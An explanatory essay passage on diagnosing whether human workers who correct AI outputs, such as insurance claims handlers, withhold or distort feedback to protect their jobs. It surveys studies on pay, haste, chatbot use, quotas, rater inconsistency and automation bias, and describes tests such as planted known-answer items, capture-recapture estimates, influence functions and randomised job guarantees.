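A model's general knowledge doesn't help when two firms would treat the same file differently. One insurer may quietly pay borderline claims from people who have been customers for twenty years, while another with the same policy wording refuses them. Nothing in the claim shows which insurer received it, or that a manager made a promise to a broker, or that an old dispute makes the office wary of one surveyor. A model could learn some of this from records. If the insurer keeps final invoices, the model could compare them with the first estimates to find builders who pad their prices. But it can't recover a promise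 that was made by phone and never written down.

Wrong corrections can harm larger models too. The models that lost 5.7 to 12.1 points in Zhu and Kang's database exercises had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Halving the average score gap took about twice as many random swaps in the larger of Wu's two reward models as in the smaller one, but swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed what both had learned.

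A capable model might identify the handler's 40 approvals as unusual. But if the developer tells it to ignore approvals that conflict with general knowledge, it may also ignore an insurer's genuine exceptions.

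## Ruling out haste, low pay and unclear tasks

A claims handler who lets 40 wrong drafts through may be protecting her job. She may also be rushed, confused or too trusting of the AI, and these causes are probably much more common. Researchers have measured several of them directly, but there is still little evidence that workers give bad corrections on purpose.

A developer who looks first for deliberate withholding will therefore tend to accuse the wrong people. Suppose that 10 of an insurer's 200 handlers are withholding corrections, and that the insurer flags anyone who lets an unusual number of exceptions through. If this flags nine of the ten but also one in five of the other 190, the insurer has 47 suspects, 38 of whom are not withholding anything. Even if it wrongly flagged only one in twenty, about half the suspects would be innocent. It is better to check the data first for signs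 of haste, low pay and unclear tasks.

### Pay and haste

Several experiments on pay and quality took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small sums. Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people there to do more tasks but not to do each one better, according to *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015). Mason and Watts suspected that workers judge fair pay by what they are offered, so a higher rate soon seems like no more than the work deserves.

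*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen ways of motivating people to analyse the content of websites and similar material. Most had little effect on quality. People were more accurate when they had to think about how others would answer and their pay depended on it, an idea related to peer prediction.

Ho and colleagues thought that the bonuses for good work in that experiment, 3 cents on top of 30, were too small. In their own experiment, they paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other people found, and they found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people with no bonus. Giving everyone the extra dollar worked equally well, but cost $1.50 a person instead of 97 cents. In a later round, a bonus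 of 5 cents made little difference.

The tasks where a bonus didn't help are just as informative for a developer trying to diagnose bad feedback. A $1 bonus also helped people spot differences between pictures, but not copy out handwriting or transcribe heavily accented speech. They were already 95% accurate with the handwriting, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, and probably couldn't make out the rest however hard they listened.

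The time people took showed the same division. People found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent proofreading, and those who looked at the pictures for longer also did better. With handwriting and speech, extra time made no clear difference. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting time against quality. If an insurer finds that handlers who spend longer on a draft catch more errors, haste is a likely cause, and more time or better pay may help. If time makes no difference, the handlers may lack the knowledge to spot the errors, or may be keeping quiet about them.

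*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that paying by the task encourages people to rush, because they earn more by finishing sooner. A salaried handler who must clear forty drafts before she can go home is under similar pressure. If her errors are concentrated in the last hour of the day, reducing her workload is a better first step than investigating her.

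Changes in pay matter too. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of a bonus for good work made no difference by itself. But when people did two tasks of the same kind in a row, their effort and the quality of their work rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. A data firm that scraps its contracts and restarts the work at a lower rate, as Wilkins described, should therefore expect worse corrections even from people who aren't worried about AI. If the pay cut comes in the same week as news about automation, the firm will struggle to tell which one made the corrections worse.

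Higher pay could also backfire. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that people who work mainly for money lose interest in the task and look for shortcuts. Data platforms then raise rewards and tighten control, which makes the work even less interesting. Their main evidence is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who were promised a reward drew less in their free time once the rewards stopped, and their pictures were slightly worse than other children's.

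Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which students answered questions from IQ tests. Those who received a very small payment for each correct answer did worse than those who received none, while a larger payment improved results. This is weak evidence about contractors on $85 an hour, few of whom would do the work for nothing. It may be more relevant to employees who correct an AI's drafts out of professional pride. An insurer that starts paying its claims handlers a few cents per correction could get less careful corrections than it used to get for free.

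### Getting an AI to do the work

Some feedback workers save time by asking a chatbot for the answer. The correction then contains what an AI could already produce and leaves out what the worker knows, so it can look as if the worker deliberately withheld that knowledge.

In 2023, researchers were already reporting that crowd workers used language models to finish faster. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that published estimates of how often this happens range from 0% to 35%. Most came from a single study of one kind of task, and some researchers had chosen tasks that invite AI use. The estimates also relied on people's own reports or on detection software, and different detectors often disagree.

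Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them with those people's records on the survey platform Prolific. Of these, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but they had done so in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, produced 64% of the assisted submissions. More than half of the assisted submissions included AI help with something personal, such as an attitude or a preference.

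Prolific's participants mostly answer surveys, and the records omit chatbots other than ChatGPT, so the rate among AI trainers could be quite different. It may well be higher, since participants used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid studies. Participants also had little to fear from getting caught. The researchers could confirm in 60 submissions that the instructions banned AI, that the participant used it anyway and that a payment decision followed, and all 60 were paid.

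AI trainers face harsher consequences. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media into contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Two of the three contractors 404 Media spoke to said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that it happened all the time and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. The accounts are anonymous and include no count, so they show that dismissals happened in September 2026 but not how common the practice is.

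The reviewers who check these contractors' work are not allowed to use detection software, because the project's guidelines call it unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, frequent dashes and unusually fast work. An experienced handler might be fast, and anyone who writes fifty similar explanations a day will repeat herself, so the advice to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" is sensible. But the guidelines also forbid reviewers to tell people why they are under suspicion, which makes it harder for cheats to hide what they do and for innocent people to defend themselves.

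An insurer can check who gives the thin corrections. In the Prolific data, people who used ChatGPT more in general also used it more on studies. If a few keen chatbot users give thin corrections on every kind of claim, that suggests a shortcut. Withholding knowledge is a more plausible explanation if the thin corrections are limited to marine claims and come from the only people who understand them.

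### Filling a quota

Targets can also fill a dataset with junk. In *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong studied a large Chinese medical-device company that had built an AI assistant for its staff. In the first month only 15% of employees tried the assistant, so the company ordered about 5,000 of them to send it at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

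Many more people tried the assistant, but 31% of all queries either repeated an earlier query word for word or had nothing to do with work. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries early in the month, and between 7% and 8% in the last few days.

After three months, staff complained that meeting the target took too much time, and headquarters halved it. Some branches switched at once, others later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare branches that had switched with those that hadn't. The lower target cut the average employee's queries by 29 a month, and about 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. The number of useful queries barely changed. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, although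 the researchers had sales figures from only eight branches.

The quota was evidently the main cause of the junk queries, since much of the junk disappeared when the quota fell, even though the assistant had not changed and threatened employees' jobs as much as before. A manager who saw the original queries might have concluded that employees were sabotaging a tool they feared, and some may have feared it.

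These employees were asking questions, not correcting an AI, but a quota for corrections would probably have a similar effect. If an insurer demanded 20 edits a week from each handler, it could expect many trivial ones, such as changed commas. Exact repeats and a rush before the weekly deadline would suggest that handlers were trying to fill the quota. Clustering around a number is harder to interpret, because workers sometimes set their own limits. Donald Roy's drill operators clustered just below a limit they had set to protect their piece rates. The company in China had announced the number 200 itself, but if handlers cluster around a number that no manager has mentioned, they may have agreed on it among themselves.

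### Ratings without a settled opinion

A careful, well-paid worker with no quota can still give contradictory feedback, because people often answer questions they have no settled opinion on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this in two public datasets of human ratings. In one, a person rated the same exchange on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, the user said hello, and the AI said hello back and offered to help.

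The researchers found 44 cases in that dataset where the same person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these, often because there was so little to judge. In another 14, the rater seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on the day.

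Wording mattered too. In the second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. About one in six pairs of ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

These errors didn't cancel out, because less consistent raters also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of the requests. Inconsistency alone could produce a lopsided pattern that a developer might mistake for an attempt to make the AI more permissive.

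The filtered verdicts may still be wrong. Part of the link may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model. They could not predict who would be inconsistent from people's backgrounds, politics or personalities, so screening applicants on those traits wouldn't solve the problem. Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

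A developer can detect unsettled opinions with little extra work by showing people a few of the same items again some weeks later, either unchanged or reworded. This won't reveal people who understand the instructions differently. If the task is to choose the more "helpful" letter, one handler may consistently choose the more informative letter and another the kinder one. The simplest way to find out is to ask them what they took the word to mean.

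If a clearer instruction ends the disagreement, the task was unclear. Some disagreements will remain. Two experienced handlers may both know the policy thoroughly and still disagree about whether a hose that dripped for nine days counts as a slow leak. Neither is making an error, and a developer who treats the minority view as sabotage will lose a legitimate opinion and perhaps the handler too.

### Trusting the draft too much or too little

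When handlers correct an AI's draft, the draft affects what they notice. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) gave 18 senior medical students and graduates a tedious job that required medical training. They had to find every symptom, drug and procedure in a set of hospital notes and match each one to a list of more than 400,000 medical concepts. In the second stage, most participants received notes in which software had already labelled about three-quarters of the terms, usually the easy ones.

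Participants with suggestions found a median of 58% of the terms that the software had left unmarked, even though the pre-filled labels in theory left them free to concentrate on these difficult terms. Participants without suggestions found 74%, but there were only three of them, so that comparison is shaky. Levy and colleagues also compared participants' results with their own from the first stage, when nobody had pre-filled labels. Participants who were then given pre-filled labels found 12% fewer of the harder terms on average, while the others found 4% more.

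The participants didn't notice. In a survey afterwards, everyone who received the labels said the labels made the remaining terms easier to find. One was sure they had freed up energy for the unmarked text, although that person's results had got slightly worse.

Participants were better at fixing visible mistakes. When the software attached the wrong label to a term, the typical participant accepted it 17% of the time, though one person accepted 58% of wrong labels and another 8%. These differences were unrelated to how well people did the task without help, but faster workers tended to accept more errors.

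An AI's draft can distract an expert, so that she corrects what the AI wrote but doesn't add what it missed, which is often the most valuable thing she could have contributed. Of the innocent causes, this one looks most like withholding to a developer. One way to investigate is to give her some files with no draft. If she mentions the clean boards around a split hose when she writes the letter herself, but not when she edits the AI's letter, the draft is probably distracting her. Someone hiding that knowledge would have reason to leave it out both times.

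People can also rely too little on an AI's advice when they want to look independent. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with advice from an AI. The freelancers gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could switch to it. An evaluator would later help choose 30% of them for a second job at double the pay. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, they switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, this fell to 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

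They did this even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge only expected accuracy. Almog's evidence suggests that they were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. The fear had some basis, because when some of the freelancers later rated each other, they marked a person down slightly more for taking the AI's advice three extra times than for getting one answer wrong.

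If a handler knows that her manager can see how often she accepts the AI's drafts, she may change some that were already right. Those edits could look like distortion or an attempt to make the AI seem less capable than it is. An easy way to check would be to hide the acceptance rate from managers for a few weeks. If the needless edits decline while the threat to her job stays the same, she was probably making them to look competent.

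### Telling the causes apart

The table compares three innocent causes (haste, low pay and unclear tasks) with withholding and distortion. In the table, haste includes asking a chatbot, filling a quota and approving drafts without much thought, because all three save effort.

Only the last column separates strategy from the other explanations on its own. Withheld corrections may cluster in difficult claims, but so do honest mistakes. Pay is only a partial guide. A general raise doesn't stop obstruction in Gans and Landry's model, but paying cutters to demonstrate the new die seems to have helped in Sialkot.

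The last column follows from the economic models. If people hold back to protect their jobs, they should hold back less when their jobs are safe, whereas a badly worded instruction is just as confusing either way. None of the studies of innocent causes varied the threat to anyone's job, so this prediction still needs testing.

Layoffs leave the remaining staff with more work and worry, which can make honest people careless, so a developer also can't rely only on comparing corrections from before and after a round of layoffs. It would be more suspicious if handlers settled claims as well as before but stopped writing down their reasons. Even then, a heavier workload might explain the missing reasons, which is why randomised tests of the job threat are so useful.

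| Cause | Where the errors fall | Do they depend on difficulty? | Do they respond to pay or instructions? | Do they change when the threat to the job changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste | Across all kinds of claims, especially late in the day or before a deadline | Yes, most errors are in claims that take time to check | Yes, to more time, a lower quota or a large enough bonus for quality | Not directly, though worry or extra work may make people careless |
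| Confusion | Where the wording is vague, often with different answers from the same person | Partly, but unclear wording can spoil easy claims too | Clearer instructions help, but pay does little | No |
| Honest disagreement | In borderline claims, with each person consistently on one side | Yes, if "difficult" means open to argument | Only if the insurer sets a rule that settles the question | No |
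| Withholding | In explanations and rare exceptions that few others understand | Mostly on how scarce the knowledge is and how easily anyone would notice the gap | Not to clearer instructions or a general raise, but perhaps to a large payment for sharing | Yes, people should share more when their jobs are safe |
| Distortion | Where a wrong answer would make the AI look unready or keep work for people | Not necessarily, and errors in easy claims from a skilled worker are a warning sign | Not to clearer instructions, but perhaps to a large payment for accuracy | Yes, false corrections should become rarer when jobs are safe |

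## Testing whether feedback is strategic

Without changing anyone's job prospects, a developer can check whether corrections are accurate, whether knowledge is missing and which labels caused errors in a reward model. These checks help locate flawed or incomplete feedback, but only a test that changes the threat to people's jobs can show why a worker gave it. The procedures below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

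### Planting claims with known answers

The simplest test is to mix old claims, whose right answers the insurer already knows, into handlers' ordinary work. The insurer gives handlers a draft for each one and counts how often they send back the wrong decision. Data firms call such items "gold" or "golden" questions.

Suppose an honest handler normally gets 5% of these claims wrong, and one who has started holding back gets 15% wrong. The insurer gives every handler 60 of them and looks more closely at anyone who makes seven or more errors. If a handler is equally likely to err on each claim, and errors are independent, the honest handler makes three errors on average and has about a 3% chance of reaching seven, while the one holding back makes nine on average and has about an 82% chance.

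In the office of 200 handlers described earlier, 10 of whom are holding back, this alarm flags about eight of the 10 and about six of the other 190.

A second set of 60 claims would clear nearly all of the six honest handlers flagged by chance. It wouldn't clear people who make many errors for innocent reasons, because repeating the test measures a handler's error rate more precisely but doesn't show the cause of the errors. Suppose 20 of the 190 honest handlers are so overworked that they also get 15% wrong. The first round would then flag about 30 people, and about 20 would still be flagged after the second, of whom only about seven are holding back.

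The choice of claims matters as much as the number. The handler who let 40 wrong drafts through in 1,000 made all her errors on exceptions. Sixty claims drawn at random from her work would contain about three exceptions, so she would set off the alarm only about 1% of the time, less often than an honest colleague with a 5% error rate. If 30 of the 60 claims were exceptions like hers, she would let about 24 of them through. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found a similar pattern on a website where people do small paid tasks. Good workers clearly outperformed poor ones on the harder tasks but were hardly any better on the easy ones.

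Even honest handlers miss more exceptions when the exceptions are harder, so the insurer needs a new threshold for a harder test. It could set one by giving the same claims to people with no reason to hold back, such as recently retired handlers.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend test items that have a near-certain answer and look like ordinary work. If careful people split evenly on an item, a wrong answer reveals nothing about effort. To find many suitable items, they selected the pairs of answers on which a reward model was most confident. For the most confident tenth of pairs, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six public datasets they tried.

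Testing workers on claims the model is already confident about is a good way to catch inattention, but not withheld expertise, because those claims probably aren't exceptions the model has yet to learn. The insurer needs claims that were hard to decide at the time but have a certain answer now, perhaps because an engineer later examined the pipe or the builder sent a final invoice.

Handlers also must not be able to recognise the test claims, because anyone who is holding back could do her best on those alone. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* warns that when a developer reuses a small pool of items, workers notice the repeats and flag them. An insurer would have to take old claims from another office, update their dates and prices, and retire each after a few uses.

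Liu and colleagues ran a study with 90 people on Prolific to test how much it matters whether test items are disguised. Some test items looked like ordinary work items, while the rest contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, they compared how accurate people were on the rest of the work if they got every test item right and if they missed at least one. The gap in accuracy was wider for the disguised items, so these better separated careful people from careless ones.

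They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred items. Adding more helps less than one might expect, because a strategic worker adjusts to the threshold. A handler who knows that seven errors trigger a review could let her error rate rise to 8% and be reviewed only about 20% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' model, where workers earn a bonus for passing, a longer test makes the result more predictable, so a worker can safely ease off until she is just above the pass mark.

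If workers didn't react to the test, the uncertainty about whether a good worker passes would shrink exponentially with the number of items, n. When they do react, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 60 items to 240 would cut the uncertainty by a little over half.

This test is fairly cheap. If each claim takes five minutes, 60 claims take a handler five hours. At $37 an hour, that costs $185 per handler, or $37,000 for an office of 200. But the test measures only decisions. To catch missing reasons, the insurer would also have to check the notes, which it can do when it knows what the deciding clue was.

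### Estimating what nobody has written down

Known-answer items can only test knowledge the insurer already has. To estimate how much it lacks, the insurer can ask two experts to independently list the exceptions they know, then check how much the lists overlap. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the first catch, release it, and see how many marked fish are in the second.

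Suppose one expert lists 40 exceptions and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The first list contains two-thirds of the second. If it also contains two-thirds of all the exceptions, there are 60 in total (40 × 30 / 20). The two lists name 50 different exceptions, so about 10 are still unlisted. *Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, a letter in a medical research journal, gives this formula and Chapman's version, which corrects a bias in it and also gives about 60 here.

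The calculation works only if the experts' lists are independent, meaning that an exception on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The lists aren't independent if both experts withhold the same exceptions, and the method can't count exceptions that neither would ever mention. If both withhold the same 20, there are really 80 exceptions and the insurer is missing 30, but the lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 60.

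The estimate can be too low even if both experts are honest. Suppose 30 of the 60 exceptions are well known, and each expert remembers 90% of them. The other 30 are obscure, and each expert remembers 30%. Each will then list about 36, with 27 in common, which gives an estimate of 48. Their combined list would have 45, so the insurer would think it was missing three exceptions when it was missing 15. If the experts specialise in different kinds of claim, their lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high.

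Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count infections. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also report the case to other registers, so the registers overlap too much and the estimates are too low. The review strongly recommends using at least three sources, but found only one study that did. Software companies have used the method to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were much too low. An insurer with two lists should therefore suspect that it is missing more than 10 exceptions.

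A retired handler could help, because she no longer has a job to protect. Suppose she lists 25 exceptions, and only 15 are among the 50 that the insurer already has. If those 50 were five-sixths of the total, about 21 of hers should have been among them. Based on her list, the estimated total is about 83 (50 × 25 / 15). Her former colleagues may be withholding many exceptions, or she may remember rules that the insurer has since dropped. Someone has to review her 10 extra exceptions to find out, and any that are still valid can go into the training data.

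### Tracing errors through the training data

A developer with access to the reward model can also trace the model's mistakes back to the labels that caused them. An influence function estimates how much the model's errors on a set of trusted test cases would rise or fall if one training label counted slightly more. The formula is −g · H⁻¹ · h, where h is the gradient of the model's error on that label, a list of how much the error would change if each of the model's internal numbers increased slightly. g is the same gradient for the test cases, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains those numbers. A high score means the label is making the model worse on the test cases.

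Min and colleagues used this method to look for labels they had reversed to favour long or flattering answers. When they compared a random reversed label with a random ordinary one, the reversed label had the more suspicious score 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and the other statistical methods gave about 60%. As few as 50 trusted test cases were enough. But the figure fell to 62% when the test cases came from a different dataset, so an insurer couldn't rely on test cases drawn from another insurer's claims.

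In another test, using labels that nobody had tampered with, people checked the 100 labels the method rated most suspicious and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. A random sample had only 13 errors, so the scores are useful for choosing which labels to recheck. But because many of the most suspicious labels were correct, a developer shouldn't treat a suspicious score as proof.

Min and colleagues scored individual labels. An insurer that records who made each correction could add up the scores for each handler, but the totals would be easy to misread. If one handler deals with all the burst hoses, most of the labels that affect burst-hose decisions will be hers, whether they are good or bad. The scores also measure disagreement with the trusted cases. If managers wrote those cases, a handler who honestly believes that a nine-day drip isn't a slow leak may look like a saboteur.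 The method can pick out an approved draft that should have failed, but a handler who settles a claim by phone leaves no label to score.

The model's behaviour also becomes harder to trace to one person over time. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows a customer-service worker's correction from a log into preference pairs, then into an add-on to the model and finally into a successor system. It concludes that once training has absorbed a correction, attributing the model's behaviour to one contributor is approximate and contested. In a successor system, attribution is barely possible unless the company has recorded what each stage was derived from. An insurer that wants to trace errors should do so soon after training.

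Influence scores could also help workers give feedback closer to an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who gave different weight to qualities such as correctness and length. Using the scores to adjust the non-expert's weights raised their agreement by 15.8%. Real people won't adjust their judgments so precisely, but an insurer could show a handler the labels that conflict most with the trusted cases and ask her to explain them.

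In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose another check, which doesn't require a known answer for each claim. Two models of unequal quality answer the same request, and a person chooses between the answers without knowing which model wrote which. Careful people should choose the better model's answer more often. In their formula, a person picks that answer with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where μ is how often a fully careful person would pick it, and η is the person's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care.

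Suppose an insurer compares letters from its current system with letters from an old one, and careful handlers prefer the current system's letter 80% of the time. A handler who prefers it 65% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. But with only 50 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.94, which covers almost the whole range from random clicking to consistently careful work. The insurer would need about 240 comparisons from her to get within 0.2 of the true figure.

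The method works better for cleaning data than for judging individuals. Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons. They trained one model on everyone's data and another without the least attentive fifth of users, then counted how often each model's answers beat those of the model they had started from. Dropping the inattentive users raised this win rate by four to six percentage points in three of four settings, and by one point in the other. When both answers in a comparison came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because careful users had no better model to prefer.

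Cai and Li designed their formula to detect carelessness. If a handler deliberately chose the worse letters, she would pick the current system's letter less than half the time, and η would have to be negative. A developer could extend the formula to allow this, but a handler who had misread the instructions would produce the same result. Distortion would be harder to detect if it were limited to one type of claim. If a handler reversed 60% of her choices on burst hoses alone, and these were 5% of her claims, the share of all claims on which she picked the current system's letter would fall only from 80% to about 78%.

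### Giving half the workers a job guarantee

The insurer could test motive directly by promising a randomly chosen half of its handlers that they won't lose their jobs to the AI system for, say, three years. The other half would keep their existing terms. Both halves would have the same kinds of claims, pay, instructions and workload, and the insurer would measure their accuracy using items with known answers. Random selection spreads tired, confused and hurried people roughly evenly between the halves. If the handlers with the guarantee then catch more hard exceptions or write fuller reasons, the guarantee probably caused the difference.

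The other procedures can't show whether a handler is hiding a rule, because they leave the threat to her job in place. A handler who is hiding a rule and one who doesn't know it can make the same errors, leave the same gap in a list and get the same influence score. Guaranteeing their jobs can help distinguish them, because only the handler who already knows the rule could then start sharing it.

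A guarantee could still improve the work of handlers who are already honest, by making them less worried or more grateful. The insurer can check for this by giving every handler some claims that will train the system and some that won't, and telling her which are which. The table shows what accuracy might look like under each explanation.

| Terms and type of work | If handlers are holding back | If handlers are distracted by worry |
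|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, claims train the system | 85% | 85% |
| No guarantee, claims don't train it | 90% | 85% |
| Guarantee, claims train the system | 90% | 90% |
| Guarantee, claims don't train it | 90% | 90% |

Handlers who are protecting their jobs have a reason to do worse work only when the system is learning from them and their jobs are at risk, whereas worry should affect all their work. The test works only if handlers believe both promises, so the insurer has to keep them. If it says that certain claims won't train the system, it can't add them to the training data later.

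Such a test needs a large sample. Suppose the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The standard formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05², or about 680 claims in each group.

That figure is too low because some handlers are better at the job than others, so results on claims decided by the same handler are correlated. If each handler decides 50 claims and the correlation between her results is 0.05, the insurer has to multiply the figure by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. It then needs about 2,350 claims in each group, which takes about 47 handlers per group, or 94 altogether.

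Comparing the same people on both types of work requires fewer people, because stable differences in skill cancel out. About 13 handlers without a guarantee, each deciding 50 claims of each type, would be enough if they all reacted the same way. They probably won't, so the insurer should plan for more.

Even a large test would miss a few strategic people among many honest ones. If 10 handlers in 200 let their accuracy slip from 95% to 85%, the average falls by half a percentage point. To detect that drop, the insurer would need about 31,000 independent claims in each group, or more than 2,000 handlers on the assumptions above. A test that finds no difference is therefore good evidence against widespread withholding, but provides very little evidence about whether one specialist is withholding knowledge about marine claims.

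The insurer also can't use the result to identify who is holding back. It never sees how a handler would have done both with and without the guarantee at the same time. It can compare her on both types of work, but with 50 claims of each, luck alone will often produce a gap of six or seven percentage points, which is larger than the five-point effect it is looking for.

The guarantee is also the most expensive of these procedures. If the insurer would otherwise have cut 12 of the 47 guaranteed jobs one year before the guarantee ended, keeping those handlers would cost about $920,000 in wages at $37 an hour. The insurer would get a year's work from them, and perhaps better training data.

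The closest thing to this test in a real company is an experiment that started in July 2026, described in *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026). A large consulting firm invited about 5,000 employees, in roughly 300 teams, to train AI agents on their own knowledge. In half the teams, employees who train agents can earn recognition, better promotion prospects and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The main outcome is whether employees sign up. The firm is also telling a random half of employees that it may combine similar agents, and the rest that their agents will compete.

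Employees can also make their decision depend on how many similar colleagues take part. That should help show whether people keep quiet because others do, as in the office that can settle into either secrecy or openness. But the researchers plan to measure sign-ups, time and effort, not whether employees teach their agents correctly. The experiment also offers a promotion without removing a threat, so if more people sign up, it may simply be because they want the promotion. And the researchers expect only 10% to 20% of employees to answer the survey, so the most reluctant people may be missing from the results.

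### Consent, false accusations and the effects of watching

An insurer can be open about most of this without spoiling the tests. It can tell handlers that some claims have known answers, but not which ones. It can also tell them that it is tracing errors in the training data and who will see the results. Real consent also requires a way to refuse, which few employers offer. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75% of American firms collected data on workers through monitoring tools, and 90% of those firms gave workers no way to opt out.

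The job guarantee is harder to explain openly. In the consulting firm's experiment, people in the comparison group don't know that the rewards exist. If an insurer's handlers found out that colleagues had a guarantee and they didn't, some might resent it and do worse. The insurer might then mistake the gap between the groups for evidence that these handlers had been holding back all along. Assigning the guarantee to whole offices at random, as the consulting firm did with teams, makes handlers less likely to hear about it but requires more people.

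A fairer design would give everyone the guarantee but start it at different times, and compare those who have it with those still waiting. But a handler who knows that her guarantee begins in March has less to fear in January, so the difference between the groups would probably be smaller.

Both groups need the same explanation of how the system learns from them, because what people hear about training also matters, as the video did in the $10 experiment summarised by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. If only the guaranteed group heard a detailed explanation, it could cancel out the benefit of the guarantee.

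Monitoring can discourage workers from withholding information by making it easier to catch, but it can also prompt them to withhold more. A claims handler who had never thought of settling claims by phone to keep information out of her notes might start when she hears that the insurer is scoring them.

Being watched can also make people's work worse even when they aren't acting strategically. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment in which a company used AI to track employees' behaviour and suggest improvements. The feedback made employees more productive, but telling them it came from AI made them less productive. Almog's freelancers took less of the AI's advice when an evaluator could see how often they took it. They could have made up for this by working harder on their own first answers, but those answers were no more accurate than before.

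Infrequent, announced tests are safer than constant secret ones. Secret monitoring would avoid workers' immediate reaction to being monitored, but those who later discovered it would have good reason to distrust every other promise, including a job guarantee. Giving workers some say over what happens to their material would also help. When Song and colleagues asked professionals what would make them more willing to contribute, credit and continuing control, such as the right to correct or withdraw their material, mattered more to people sharing with AI than to people sharing with humans.

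The worst mistake would be to treat a statistical flag as proof of dishonesty. If the insurer dismissed all 14 handlers who made seven or more errors, about six honest people would lose their jobs. The remaining handlers would learn that a run of errors on hard claims can get them fired, and might start avoiding hard claims or leaving out any reasoning that a reviewer could question. The insurer would lose the corrections it was trying to protect, and might also lose the only person who understands marine claims.

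The insurer can protect the model without accusing anyone. A second handler can recheck a sample of the flagged handlers' exceptions, and the developer can leave doubtful labels out of training until someone has reviewed them. A manager can ask the handlers what made the claims difficult, which may reveal a confusing instruction or an impossible workload. Some of the eight who really are holding back may say they are afraid for their jobs, and they are more likely to admit it if the insurer has promised in advance not to use the test results to discipline anyone.

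## Combining corrections so that a few people cannot steer the result

Having a second handler recheck a claim helps only if the developer knows what to do when the two handlers disagree. Statisticians and computer scientists have many ways to combine answers from people who may be careless, mistaken or dishonest. Most of these methods work well when a few people are unreliable and the rest make independent mistakes. They can fail completely when most people leave out the same thing, which is a real risk when everyone supplying corrections fears for the same jobs.

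### Counting votes

The simplest method is to ask several people and go with the majority. Suppose five handlers each decide whether the insurer should pay for the kitchen floor. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if two of the five always give the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three of the others are right, which happens 51% of the time.

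If honest handlers are right 80% of the time, larger groups do better only when fewer than 37.5% of their members always answer wrongly. In a group of 15 where six (40%) always answer wrongly, the nine honest handlers cast 7.2 correct votes on average. A majority takes eight, so the group is right only 44% of the time.

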